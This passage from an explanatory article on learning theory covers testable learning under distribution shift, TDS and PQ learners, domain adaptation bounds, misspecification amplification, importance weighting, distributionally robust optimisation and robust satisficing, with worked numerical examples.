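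Conversely, Bun and colleagues can turn a test of this kind into a tester-learner, but they need membership queries, which let the learner make up an input and ask for its label. With queries, their method returns an actual halfspace or decision tree, which is simpler than the high-degree polynomial that polynomial regression returns even when the user wanted a halfspace. Without queries, a learner can still return this simpler output, but the error bound becomes 3·opt + ε. Some of their general results bound only the number of examples and give no efficient way to carry out the test. Their paper also reports concurrent work from 2026 showing that a testable learner with queries cannot run faster than ordinary agnostic learning from samples.

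### Use on real data

All of these results are theorems, and there appears to be no published implementation of a tester-learner on real data. It is therefore unknown how often one would accept a real data set, but the Gaussian version would probably accept few. A single yes/no column is enough to make it reject a data set, even after the column is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. An evenly split column fails at degree 4, like the coin flips above, and an uneven one fails at degree 3. The universal testers are not guaranteed to accept such a column either, because its two values are separate clusters.

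A practitioner could still compare moments up to degree 2 or 4 as a diagnostic. A clear mismatch would show that the learner's assumption is false, though the learner might still do well. A match would give no guarantee about the learner's error, because the soundness proof requires moments of far higher degree to match too.

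## Deciding whether a guarantee carries over to new data

A tester-learner's guarantee for its rule applies only to data from the distribution that produced the training set. A hospital that trained a diagnostic model on last year's scans may want to know how well the model will do on this year's. It has labels for the old scans but not the new ones, because no doctor has read them yet. Until one does, the hospital can learn about the new data only from the scans themselves.

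### The domain adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from labelled data of one distribution and unlabelled data of another. Its classical result limits the error of a rule h on the new data by a sum of three terms. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard form:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + discrepancy + λ.

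Labelled examples are enough to estimate the training error. The discrepancy is the largest value, over all rules f in the class, of the share of new inputs on which h and f disagree minus the share of training inputs on which they disagree. Many papers instead use the largest difference over all pairs of rules, which does not depend on h. The last term, the joint error λ, is the smallest sum of training error and new-data error that any single rule in the class achieves.

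Suppose h has a training error of 5%, and the rule f that attains λ has an error of 1% on the training data and 2% on the new data, so λ is 3%. Wherever h and f disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 6% of the training data. If the discrepancy is 4 percentage points, they disagree on at most 10% of the new data. Since f is wrong on 2% of the new data, h is wrong on at most 12%, which is 5 + 4 + 3.

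The discrepancy is never larger than the total variation distance and can be far smaller. For example, the fake Gaussian has total variation distance 1 from the true one, but any two halfspaces disagree about equally often on both, so the discrepancy is close to zero.

A moderate number of unlabelled examples is enough to estimate the discrepancy, but computing the estimate is hard. One way to find the worst f is to label every training input with h's own answer and every new input with the opposite answer, then find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. This amounts to learning from contradictory labels, which is intractable for halfspaces in general. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees. *Efficient Discrepancy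 Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that computing it is hard in general.

The joint error, λ, is a different problem because no amount of computation can determine it. Suppose that 30% of papayas are green, and growers switch to a variety in which every kind of green papaya that used to taste bad now tastes good, and vice versa. The mix of colours and softness stays the same, so the discrepancy is zero. But any rule is wrong about each green papaya either before or after the switch, so λ is at least 30%. A buyer who has not tasted the new fruit cannot tell this market from one where nothing has changed.

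A learner can also try to shrink the discrepancy by reweighting the training examples to resemble the new data. Stavropoulos points out that this can raise λ by an arbitrary amount without the learner detecting it.

### Rejecting a data set or rejecting single inputs

More recent theory allows the learner to refuse to make predictions on new data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), in which the learner may reject the whole new data set. In PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and others introduced in 2020, the learner may refuse single inputs. P and Q stand for the distributions of the training data and the new data. A PQ learner returns a prediction rule and a selector that determines which inputs the rule should be used on.

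| | TDS learning | PQ learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled training examples and unlabelled new examples | The same |
| What it may reject | The whole new data set | Single inputs |
| Promise on acceptance | The rule is wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs | At most a share ε of new inputs are both accepted and misclassified |
| Limit on rejection | It must accept if the training and new inputs have the same distribution | It may reject at most a share ε of training inputs |

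Both guarantees hold with high probability. In this basic form they require clean labels, meaning that one rule in the class labels both the training data and the new data correctly, so λ is zero. Neither model restricts the distribution of the new inputs.

The PQ guarantee is weaker than it may look, because it limits mistakes as a share of all new inputs, not just those the rule answers. If the selector accepts only 5% of the new inputs, an ε of 1% allows one answer in five to be wrong. The limit on rejection prevents this when the shift is small. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) explain in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the share of new inputs the selector rejects is at most the total variation distance plus ε. If 3% of a hospital's new scans come from an unfamiliar machine and the rest are like the old ones, a PQ learner with ε = 1% rejects at most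 4% of the new scans, while a TDS learner may reject all of them.

Any PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner. The procedure is to run the PQ learner, measure the share of new inputs that its selector refuses, and reject the whole data set if that share is clearly above ε. Without a shift, the selector refuses at most about an ε share of inputs, so the data set passes. When a data set passes, the rule's total error is at most the ε from accepted inputs plus the small share of refused ones. How to turn a TDS learner into a PQ learner is much less obvious, because a TDS learner that rejects a data set doesn't show which inputs caused the rejection.

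A TDS learner must accept if the inputs have kept their distribution, so it accepts even the new variety of green papaya. When labels may be arbitrary, the guarantee is therefore only that the error is at most a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that no TDS learner can avoid this dependence on λ. Acceptance means that a change in the inputs will not hurt the rule's accuracy, provided some rule in the class is accurate on both the old and the new data.

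### Which rules have efficient certificates

The 2024 paper also gave the first efficient TDS learners. They all assume that the training inputs come from a known type of distribution, but they assume nothing about the new inputs.

| Rules | Training inputs | Labels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with boundary through the origin | Log-concave | Arbitrary | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Clean | d^O(log 1/ε) |
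| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform yes/no features | Arbitrary | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform yes/no features | Arbitrary | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform yes/no features | Arbitrary | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

Two features and a boundary through the origin are enough to illustrate the method for clean labels. Suppose the training data fix the direction of the boundary to within one degree either way. The possible boundaries sweep out two opposite wedges, each two degrees wide, and every candidate halfspace gives the same answer outside them. The wedges cover 4 of 360 degrees, so they contain 1.1% of Gaussian data. The learner measures the fraction of new inputs that fall inside the wedges. If it is 1%, the learner's rule errs on at most 1% of the new data, however much those data differ from the training data. If it is 20%, the learner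 rejects. A PQ learner can instead refuse to classify just the inputs inside the wedges, and it can build this selector without seeing the new data.

This fails for halfspaces whose boundary lies far from the origin. If nearly every training example has the same label, the sample gives almost no information about where the boundary is, and the region of disagreement can cover most of the space. The learner then always predicts the common label, which can still fail if the new data lie far out in the one direction where the other label begins. To guard against this, the learner compares the moments of the new inputs with those of a Gaussian, up to degree about log(1/ε). If the moments match closely, they limit how far the data can spread in any direction.

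For arbitrary labels, the learner compares moments up to a higher degree k, then fits a polynomial of that degree to the training labels and uses its sign as the prediction. The proof must show that a polynomial close to a good rule on the training data stays close to it on the new data. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same on both datasets when their moments match. However, this argument requires sandwiching polynomials with a small average *squared* gap, and for some classes the known ones have a much higher degree.

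Chandrasekaran and colleagues removed that requirement with a test that also uses the candidate rule h. The tester averages h(x) times each product of features, which gives the Chow parameters of h, and compares these averages on the training and new inputs. With outputs of ±1, the share of inputs on which h and f disagree is half of one minus the average of h(x)f(x). Since f lies between two polynomials that are close on average, the average of h(x)f(x) can fall only slightly below the average of h(x) times the upper polynomial, and this second average is a weighted sum of Chow parameters. If the Chow parameters and the ordinary moments match, the discrepancy between h and every rule in the class is small, so the tester never has to search the class. The error bound improves to λ + opt + O(ε), where opt is the lowest training error in the class.

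Since 2025 there have also been efficient TDS learners for neural networks that predict a number instead of a class. They allow any activation function whose output changes at a bounded rate, and they assume that the tails of the training inputs are thinner than exponential. The running time is polynomial in every parameter under stricter conditions, where the network has one hidden layer of sigmoid units and the training inputs are bounded and hypercontractive, meaning that polynomials of the inputs rarely take values far above their typical size. The new inputs may again be anything.

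For monotone functions and convex sets, certifying a rule is far harder than learning it and has the same 2^Ω(d) lower bound as in testable learning.

### Turning a rejection into a selector

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient TDS learner yields an efficient PQ learner if the TDS learner is distribution-free, meaning that it works for every distribution of training inputs. Since PQ learners also yield TDS learners, the two problems are equally hard in this setting.

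If the TDS learner accepts the new data, the selector can accept every input. If it rejects, it can tell the two distributions apart, because it would almost never reject a sample of training inputs. Suppose it uses m new inputs and accepts a training sample with a probability at least 0.003 higher than a new sample. If m training inputs are replaced with new ones one at a time, the acceptance probability falls by at least 0.003 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.003/m. The algorithm finds the position of such a replacement, fills the other positions with samples, and puts the input to be judged in that position. This gives a weak distinguisher, which guesses whether a single input came from the training data or the new data. With m = 10,000, its advantage over chance may be as small as 3 in 10 million.

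Boosting combines many weak guesses into a reliable one. Standard methods such as AdaBoost do this by reweighting the data between rounds. But if the TDS learner accepts a reweighted data set, it returns a rule that is accurate for those weights and may be inaccurate on the actual new data. It also provides no distinguisher, so the boosting cannot continue.

The proof instead uses martingale boosting, a 2005 method that sends each input through a grid of nodes, one level at a time. At each node, a weak distinguisher sends the input left or right, with training inputs slightly more likely to go right and new inputs slightly more likely to go left. The bias is about 1/m per step and chance also scatters the inputs, so the two groups take about m² levels to separate. Before adding a distinguisher at a node, the algorithm runs the TDS learner on only the training and new inputs that reach that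 node. If the learner accepts, its rule is accurate on the actual new inputs there, and the node needs no further splitting.

At the end, every region falls under one of three descriptions.

- The TDS learner accepts there. The selector accepts these inputs and uses the learner's rule for the region.
- The region is rare in training: its share of the training data is at most ε times its share of the new data. The selector rejects these inputs.
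- The region is rare in use: its share of the new data is at most ε times its share of the training data. The selector accepts, and any answer will do, because few new inputs come here.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and a region contains 0.2 of the new data. The cut-off is then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the region contains 0.001 of the training data, the selector rejects it. If it contains 0.01, the selector keeps it, even though such inputs are twenty times as common in the new data as in training. In this second case, the region is not rare in the new data either, so the TDS learner must have accepted there. Its rule is wrong on at most 1% of the region's new inputs, which adds at most 0.002 to the overall error.

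Each rejected region's share of the training data is at most 0.01 times its share of the new data. The new-data shares add up to at most 1, so the rejected regions together contain at most 0.01 of the training data. Mistakes come from the accepted regions and from the regions that are rare in use, and each group contributes at most 0.01. The paper's outline uses this rule, but the full algorithm uses fixed cut-offs for the probability of reaching a node, and its error and rejection rate are constant multiples of ε.

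The construction is polynomial but hardly practical. For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the grid has more than 400 million levels. The finished selector must also contain the TDS learner's program, because it runs the learner each time it routes an input.

It also does not apply to the learners for Gaussian training data in the table above, because the training inputs that reach a given node come from only part of the original distribution, and a Gaussian restricted to one region is usually not Gaussian. Properties that still hold after the restriction, such as bounded inputs, cause no difficulty.

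### Why halfspaces need assumptions, and how label queries help

Earlier work had shown that PQ learning is hard without assumptions on the training data, and the equivalence implies that TDS learning is too. For halfspaces, TDS learning with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. At ε = 0.01 this is about 100 halfspaces, ignoring constants, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of even two. Under cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of polynomially many halfspaces takes close to exponential time.

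Requiring a margin, so that no input lies very close to the boundary, does not help. Conjunctions of yes/no features are halfspaces with a margin, and TDS learning of them is as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs, such as "fever and cough, or rash"), which has been an open problem for decades.

With clean labels, linear programming learns a halfspace in polynomial time for any distribution of inputs. If these hardness assumptions are correct, a learner that must also certify its rule on new data can run in polynomial time only if it is limited to some input distributions.

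Klivans and colleagues got around this with label queries, which let the learner obtain the label of any input it constructs before it receives the new data. For a boundary through the origin, the learner draws Gaussian points, queries their labels, multiplies each point by its label of ±1, and averages the results. This average is a vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the positive side, so the learner can estimate the boundary to any precision, whatever the training data.

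Suppose all inputs have length 1 and the estimated direction is within γ/3 of the true one. An input's estimated distance from the boundary is then off by at most γ/3. The selector accepts inputs whose estimated distance is at least 2γ/3. Every accepted input therefore lies on the side of the true boundary that the estimate predicts, and every input whose true distance is at least γ is accepted.

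All the training data may lie within γ of the boundary, so the learner first applies a Forster transform, a rescaling that moves a reasonable share of the inputs away from any boundary through the origin. It learns to classify those inputs, sets them aside and repeats with the rest. With 10 features, each round handles at least one fortieth of the remaining training data, so less than 0.5% remains after 212 rounds. The selector rejects any new input that no round covers.

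The learned rule is more reliable than PQ learning requires, because with high probability it makes no mistakes on the inputs it accepts. But with 10 features, the proof's constants require around ten million queries per round, and the queries may be anywhere in the feature space. A doctor can label a real scan but not a random combination of pixel values, so the method suits cases where a program or a physical experiment supplies the labels.

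### When a test rejects harmless shifts

A TDS learner is required to accept only when the old and new inputs have exactly the same distribution, which is unlikely in practice. Goel and colleagues object that the moment-matching learners reject entire data sets because of tiny shifts. Suppose that a typing error sets a feature to 100 in one of every 100,000 new inputs. The fourth power of 100 is 100 million, so these errors raise the feature's average fourth power by 1,000, while the expected value for a Gaussian is only 3. The learner rejects the data set, although these inputs could raise the error by at most 0.001 percentage points.

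The tolerant learners accept whenever the total variation distance between the training and new distributions is at most a constant multiple of ε. They check that, for every low-degree polynomial p, the average of p(x)² on the new data is at most a fixed multiple of its training average. This one-sided condition replaces the requirement that the moments be equal. If some p violates it, then p(x)² exceeds some threshold far more often in the new data than in training. The algorithm removes the inputs above that threshold and checks again. Each removal takes out many more unusual inputs than ordinary ones, so the algorithm can continue until the condition holds without losing much of the ordinary data.

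For halfspaces, the tolerant TDS learners have the same form of running time as the earlier intolerant ones, d^O(log 1/ε) with clean labels and d^Õ(1/ε²) with arbitrary labels. The filter can also serve as a selector, which gave the first efficient PQ learners for Gaussian training data. With arbitrary labels, these PQ learners run in time d^Õ(1/ε⁴).

This tolerance is small. With ε = 0.01, the learner may reject a shift much larger than one percentage point, and a change in the age of a hospital's patients could easily exceed that. To cover larger shifts, Chandrasekaran and colleagues built universal TDS learners, which must accept any new data that satisfy certain mild conditions. Their learner for intersections of k halfspaces checks that few new inputs fall near the boundary of its own rule or very far from the centre. A rule that is accurate enough on Gaussian training data can differ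 from the true one only in those places. The test passes for all distributions that have bounded fourth moments and do not concentrate in any thin slab, including some with heavy tails or several clusters.

The test runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, so a user with little computing power can check a model that somebody else trained. But training takes time exponential in k⁵/ε, and the labels have to be almost perfectly clean. For k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the learner tolerates a joint error of roughly e⁻²⁰, or 2 in a billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The much slower Chow test tolerates a joint error on the order of ε.

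### Filtering with the rule's own predictions

Like the first TDS learners, the original filter of Goel and colleagues requires sandwiching polynomials with a small squared gap. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement for PQ learning by using the Chow parameters.

A selector cannot simply drop new inputs until the Chow parameters match. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the new inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the rule outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/2 on the training data and 1 on the new data. The selector is allowed to reject only a small share of the training data, so it must keep nearly all inputs between 0 and 1, and the mismatch remains.

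The new filter requires only that the averages of certain non-negative polynomials on the new data be at most a fixed multiple of their training values. It compares these averages separately for the inputs that the rule labels 1 and those it labels 0. In the example, a factor of 2 is enough. When a polynomial's average exceeds the limit, the filter removes the inputs on which that polynomial is largest and starts again.

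With uniform yes/no inputs and a constant error and rejection rate, this reduces the time for DNF formulas with s terms from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s). For halfspaces the main gain is a sharper error bound. Let η be the share of training inputs that the selector may reject, and split λ into the best joint rule's training part and new-data part. The error on accepted inputs is at most

λ_new + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

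If all three error terms are 1% and η is 10%, this comes to 21% plus ε. Letting the selector reject 20% of the training inputs brings it down to 11%. So even a little label noise makes the guarantee weak unless the selector can reject many inputs. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because in some simple examples every PQ learner has either an error rate or a rejection rate of at least the order of √λ_train.

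### A sharper benchmark for arbitrary labels

The usual TDS guarantee of λ + opt + ε is also loose when the old and new data have the same distribution. If the best rule has an error of 5% on both, then opt is 5%, λ is 10%, and the error bound is 15% plus ε, whereas the bound for ordinary agnostic learning is 5% plus ε.

Stavropoulos removes the opt term by training for small *shift multiaccuracy error* instead of the lowest error. A rule h has small shift multiaccuracy error if, for every f in the class, h and f disagree on the new inputs at most slightly more often than f errs on the training data. All of these quantities are observable because none depends on the new data's labels. If h meets the condition, its error on the new data is at most λ + ε.

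The difference shows up for papayas of one colour and softness, of which 70% are tasty. ERM answers "tasty" every time, so it disagrees with the rule "not tasty" on all of them, although that rule errs on only 70%. A rule that answers "tasty" at random 70% of the time disagrees with "not tasty" on 70% and with "tasty" on 30%, matching their error rates. This match protects the randomised rule if the unknown labels of the new data favour "not tasty". If nothing has changed, however, the randomised rule is wrong 42% of the time and ERM only 30%.

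The efficient learners also work under this stricter definition, with the same Chow test but a different training step. Stavropoulos also shows that learning under this definition is at least as hard as agnostic learning, up to a polynomial loss in the parameters. For halfspaces and Gaussian training data, algorithms that use the data only through averages therefore need d^Ω(1/ε) time, while the best known method takes d^Õ(1/ε²).

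### How shift detectors differ

Many practitioners would start with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. It needs no labels, no hypothesis class and no assumption about the training data. But it doesn't measure a rule's error, so it can detect a shift that leaves the error unchanged or find no shift when the error has risen.

With enough data, a test that compares old and new inputs will detect shifts that do not matter. Suppose the mean of one Gaussian feature moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation. With a million old and a million new inputs, the difference is about seven standard errors, so any reasonable test will detect it. But the total variation distance is 0.4%, so if the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, no rule's error can rise by more than 0.4 percentage points.

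A detector can also miss shifts that matter, particularly if it checks one feature at a time. Suppose two yes/no features are independent and evenly split in training, and a rule errs only when both are "yes", on a fifth of those inputs. Its error is 5%. If the two features always agree in the new data, each is still evenly split, so the detector sees no change. But both are now "yes" for half of the inputs, and the error is 10%. A test for any difference in total variation distance would find the change, but with many features it needs far too many examples.

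A detector is more informative if it tests only for differences between the training data and the new data that rules in the class can detect. Bun and colleagues' test against a class of distinguishers does this, and Stavropoulos proves that combining such a test with an agnostic learner is enough for TDS learning. The learner supplies a rule, and the detector checks that this rule doesn't disagree with the other rules in the class more often on the new data than on the training data.

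Disagreement between two models can reveal errors on new data even without a proof about the training distribution. If the models fit the training data equally well but give different answers on 20% of the new inputs, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more, whatever the true labels are. Agreement doesn't guarantee that either model is right, because both may be wrong on the same inputs.

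## Breaking an assumption by a measured amount

In the checks described so far, the tester uses the data without altering them. In a controlled experiment, the tester deliberately violates an assumption and increases the violation in small steps until the algorithm reaches its break point. The tester must know the data's true labels and how far the data are from the training data, so many such experiments use artificial data or add artificial changes to real data.

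### The mean and the median

Estimating the centre of a set of measurements is the simplest example. If the measurements are independent and Gaussian, the mean is the best unbiased estimate. The median has about 64% of the mean's efficiency, so it needs about 157 measurements to be as accurate as the mean is with 100.

If one of 100 measurements is wrongly recorded as a million, the mean moves by about 10,000. The median moves at most to a neighbouring value, and it stays within the range of the good measurements as long as fewer than half of all the measurements are bad. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make it arbitrarily wrong. It is 50% for the median and practically zero for the mean.

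A graded experiment gives more detail. Suppose the good measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and every bad one is 10 standard deviations too high. The errors in a very large sample are as follows.

| Share of bad data | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 0.97 |

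If the tester counts an error of half a standard deviation as failure, the mean breaks when 5% of the values are bad, and the median breaks when about 28% are. The median's breakdown point of 50% is therefore a poor guide for anyone who needs an accurate answer. If the bad values lie 100 standard deviations away, the mean breaks at 0.5%, but the median still breaks at about 28%.

A single bad measurement in 100 can make the median more accurate than the mean. With 100 clean measurements, the typical error is 0.10 for the mean and 0.125 for the median. If one of the 100 is bad and lies 10 standard deviations away, the mean's typical error rises to 0.14, while the median's stays at about 0.13.

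### A wrong model on shifted data

The next example violates two assumptions at once. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the learner can fit only straight lines, and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.0056. On inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same line has a mean squared error of about 1.34, roughly 240 times as large.

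To see how the error grows, we can move the interval in small steps. If the new inputs are spread evenly between s and s + 1, the error of the old line is

1/180 + s²/3 + s⁴.

This is 0.009 at s = 0.1, 0.02 at s = 0.2 and 0.15 at s = 0.5. With a failure level of 0.05, the break point is s = 0.32.

A line fitted to the new interval has an error of 1/180 (about 0.0056) wherever that interval lies, so the task itself has not become harder. A learner that can fit parabolas recovers y = x² exactly and has no error at any s. Shift therefore causes no error without misspecification, but the two together can cause far more error than misspecification alone.

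### How the density ratio multiplies the error

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) studied this interaction under covariate shift in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound depends on the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an input is in use than in training. Let C be the largest value of this ratio over all inputs. They assume that some function in the class is within ε of the true relation at every input, and they measure error as the average squared distance from that relation.

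With unlimited data, the argument is short. ERM's training error is at most ε², because the class contains a function with an error no larger than that. No input counts more than C times as much in the new average as in the old one, so ERM's error on the new data is at most Cε². With n examples and |F| functions in the class, the bound becomes

constant × (Cε² + C ln(|F|/δ)/n),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. More data shrink the second term but not the first. The good function, meanwhile, still has an error of at most ε² on the new data. Amortila and colleagues call the extra factor C misspecification amplification.

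They proved that ERM can do this badly by constructing a class with only two functions. For example, we can take ε = 0.05 and C = 100.

- The good function is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.0025 on any data.
- The bad function is exactly right on 99% of the training inputs and wrong by just under 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Its average squared error in training is just under 0.0025.

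With enough data, ERM picks the bad function because its training error is slightly lower. If all the new inputs come from the 1% region, that region is 100 times as likely as it was in training, and the bad function's error rises to almost 0.25. This is 100 times the error of the function that ERM rejected, and a larger training set makes ERM more likely to pick the bad one.

The error is not always amplified this much. In the straight-line example, the line x − 1/8 is off by at most 1/8 between 0 and 1, so ε² is about 0.016. If the new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, C is 10 and the bound allows an error of 0.16, but ERM's line has an error of 0.015 there. A straight line cannot be exactly right over most of the interval and very wrong in one small part, but a more flexible class may contain functions that are. For inputs above 1, C is infinite because those inputs had probability zero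 in training, so the bound gives no limit on the error.

### Comparing functions only where they disagree

The bad function is chosen because it is slightly more accurate on 99% of the inputs, where the good one is already accurate enough. Amortila and colleagues therefore proposed disagreement-based regression (DBR), which ignores such small differences.

1. For each pair of functions f and g in the class, keep only the training inputs on which their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ, such as 3ε.
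2. On those inputs, add up the squared errors of f, subtract those of g, and divide by the size of the whole sample.
3. For each f, find the rival g that makes this difference largest.
4. Return the f for which this largest difference is smallest.

In the example with two functions, τ is 0.15. On 99% of the inputs, the predictions differ by only 0.05, so DBR discards those inputs. On the remaining 1%, the bad function has a squared error of 0.25 and the good one 0.0025, so DBR returns the good function.

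With τ = 3ε, the error on the new data is at most 17ε² plus a term of the same form as the second term in ERM's limit. C no longer multiplies the misspecification error, but it still multiplies the sampling error, so a large density ratio still increases the amount of data needed. With ε = 0.05, the first term is 0.0425, compared with 0.25 for ERM in the worst case. For density ratios below 17, ERM's limit of Cε² is lower. A variant reduces the factor from 17 to 10 but needs more data.

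DBR needs no data from the new distribution, but it does require covariate shift, a finite density ratio and a function in the class that is close to the truth at *every* input. If the function is close only on average over the training data, no algorithm that must return a member of the class can avoid amplification. The user must also choose τ, though the paper shows how to set it from the data when ε is unknown. The proof also assumes a finite class and bounded values, which the authors expect they could relax.

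The main obstacle is computation. DBR compares every pair of functions, and the set of inputs it keeps changes abruptly as the functions change. The paper concludes that the method does not appear computationally tractable. DBR shows that ERM's amplification is not caused by too little information, but it currently gives practitioners no replacement for ERM.

### Reweighting towards a known distribution

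A practitioner who knows the new distribution can use a simpler method, importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by its density ratio. With unlimited data and a finite density ratio, this finds the best function in the class for the new distribution, even if the class is misspecified.

With limited data, a few examples can receive nearly all the weight. If the inputs are Gaussian and their mean moves by one standard deviation, 1,024 weighted examples are equivalent to about 377 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. If the mean moves by two standard deviations, they are equivalent to about 19.

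*TILT* (2026) describes a graded test of this problem, with high-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a deliberately misspecified neural network. At each level of shift, the learners had 1,024 labelled training examples, 1,024 unlabelled new inputs, and 128 labelled new examples for choosing between models. The results are averages over 20 trials on an independent test set of 8,192 examples.

The importance-weighting baseline deteriorated rapidly as the shift grew, because its weights became more variable. Errors in estimating the density ratio could not explain this, since the baseline used the exact ratio. The paper's own method, which adds a penalty computed on unlabelled new inputs, was the most stable at every positive level of shift, and its advantage was largest under the strongest shifts.

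### Training for the worst distribution within a radius

Often nobody knows what the new distribution will be. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) then prepares for a whole set of distributions. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the objective as

minimise over θ the maximum of E_Q[loss(θ)] over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

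Here θ stands for the model's parameters, P is the training distribution, D measures how far a new distribution Q is from P, and ρ is the radius. At ρ = 0, the objective is the ordinary average loss. For the divergences that Duchi and Namkoong study, the worst Q gives more weight to examples with a high loss, and examples with a loss below a certain cut-off have no effect on the objective.

A small calculation shows the downside of a larger radius. Suppose 90% of papayas have a sweetness of 0 and 10% have a sweetness of 1, and the learner must predict the same number for all of them. The radius here is the largest density ratio that a new distribution may have.

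| Largest density ratio | Prediction | Average squared error | Error on sweet papayas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 5 or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first increase in the radius raises the average error by only 0.01 and lowers the error on sweet papayas by 0.17. The last increase raises the average error by 0.07 and lowers the error on sweet papayas by only 0.11. At a ratio of 5, the prediction minimises the worse of the two groups' errors, and increasing the radius further does not change it. The learner does not need labels showing which group each papaya belongs to. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar limit for noisy data from several groups.

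They also show that this cost can disappear if the model is correct. In linear regression with a correct model and symmetric, single-peaked noise, the same parameters minimise both the average loss and the worst-case loss for any radius. DRO may still need more data to find them.

The graded test used 100 training examples with five Gaussian features. A halfspace generated the labels, 10% of which were then flipped. For testing, the boundary was rotated in steps from 0 to 180 degrees, with 100,000 examples drawn at each step. This changed the relation between inputs and labels but not the distribution of inputs. Without rotation, empirical risk minimization (ERM) had the lowest average loss and the most robust version of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) had the highest, but large rotations reversed this order.

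At 180 degrees every label has switched sides, so no model trained on the old labels can be expected to classify well. DRO's advantage there may come from making less confident predictions, because the test used the hinge loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. For comparison, a model that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1 at every angle. DRO's advantage therefore does not show that it learned anything about the new boundary.

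A wider set of distributions also requires more training data. For one family of divergences, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the learner's worst-case loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of n^(−1/2) or slower, where n is the number of training examples. The rate depends on how heavily the divergence penalises large density ratios. In the standard case, halving the gap takes four times the data. With a milder penalty, which admits more extreme distributions, the rate can fall to n^(−1/3), and halving the gap takes eight times the data. More data is needed because rare examples with very high losses can determine the worst case, and the training set has to include some of them. Lower bounds match these rates up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm cannot remove the need for more data.

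Nobody has a general rule for choosing the radius. Duchi and Namkoong suggest splitting the training data into groups by label value, holding out part of each group, and choosing the radius with the lowest loss on the worst group. They point out that this procedure has no guarantee beyond the shifts the chosen radius covers.

### ERM, DRO and robust satisficing

Robust satisficing doesn't require the user to choose a radius. Instead, the user sets an acceptable loss, slightly above the lowest achievable on the training data. The method then looks for the decision whose loss rises most slowly above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, August 2026) compares it with ERM and DRO.

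They measure shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. It can be finite even if the new data contain values that never occurred in training. Let d be this distance between the old and new distributions, and L the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data move. Apart from sampling error and a term that all three methods share, the bounds on excess loss are:

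- **ERM:** L × d.
- **DRO with radius r:** L × (the part of d beyond r), plus a penalty for the worst case within the radius.
- **Robust satisficing:** k × d plus the extra training loss that the user accepts, where k is at most L and falls as the user accepts more.

These are upper bounds, so a method with a smaller bound does not necessarily have a smaller actual loss. In the paper's example, a decision x between 0 and 1 has a loss of |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. ERM chooses x = 1, as does DRO with a radius of 0.5. Robust satisficing with an allowed extra loss of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4.

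| New value of z | Loss of ERM and DRO | DRO bound | Loss of robust satisficing | Robust satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

In this example, DRO performs no better than ERM, and its bound is never lower than ERM's bound, which is exact here. Robust satisficing helps when z shifts far upward but does worse when z falls to 0.5 or stays the same.

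In theory, whether DRO or robust satisficing has the better bounds depends on what the user knows about the shift. The bounds favour DRO when the user knows the shift's size but not its direction, and can favour robust satisficing when the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

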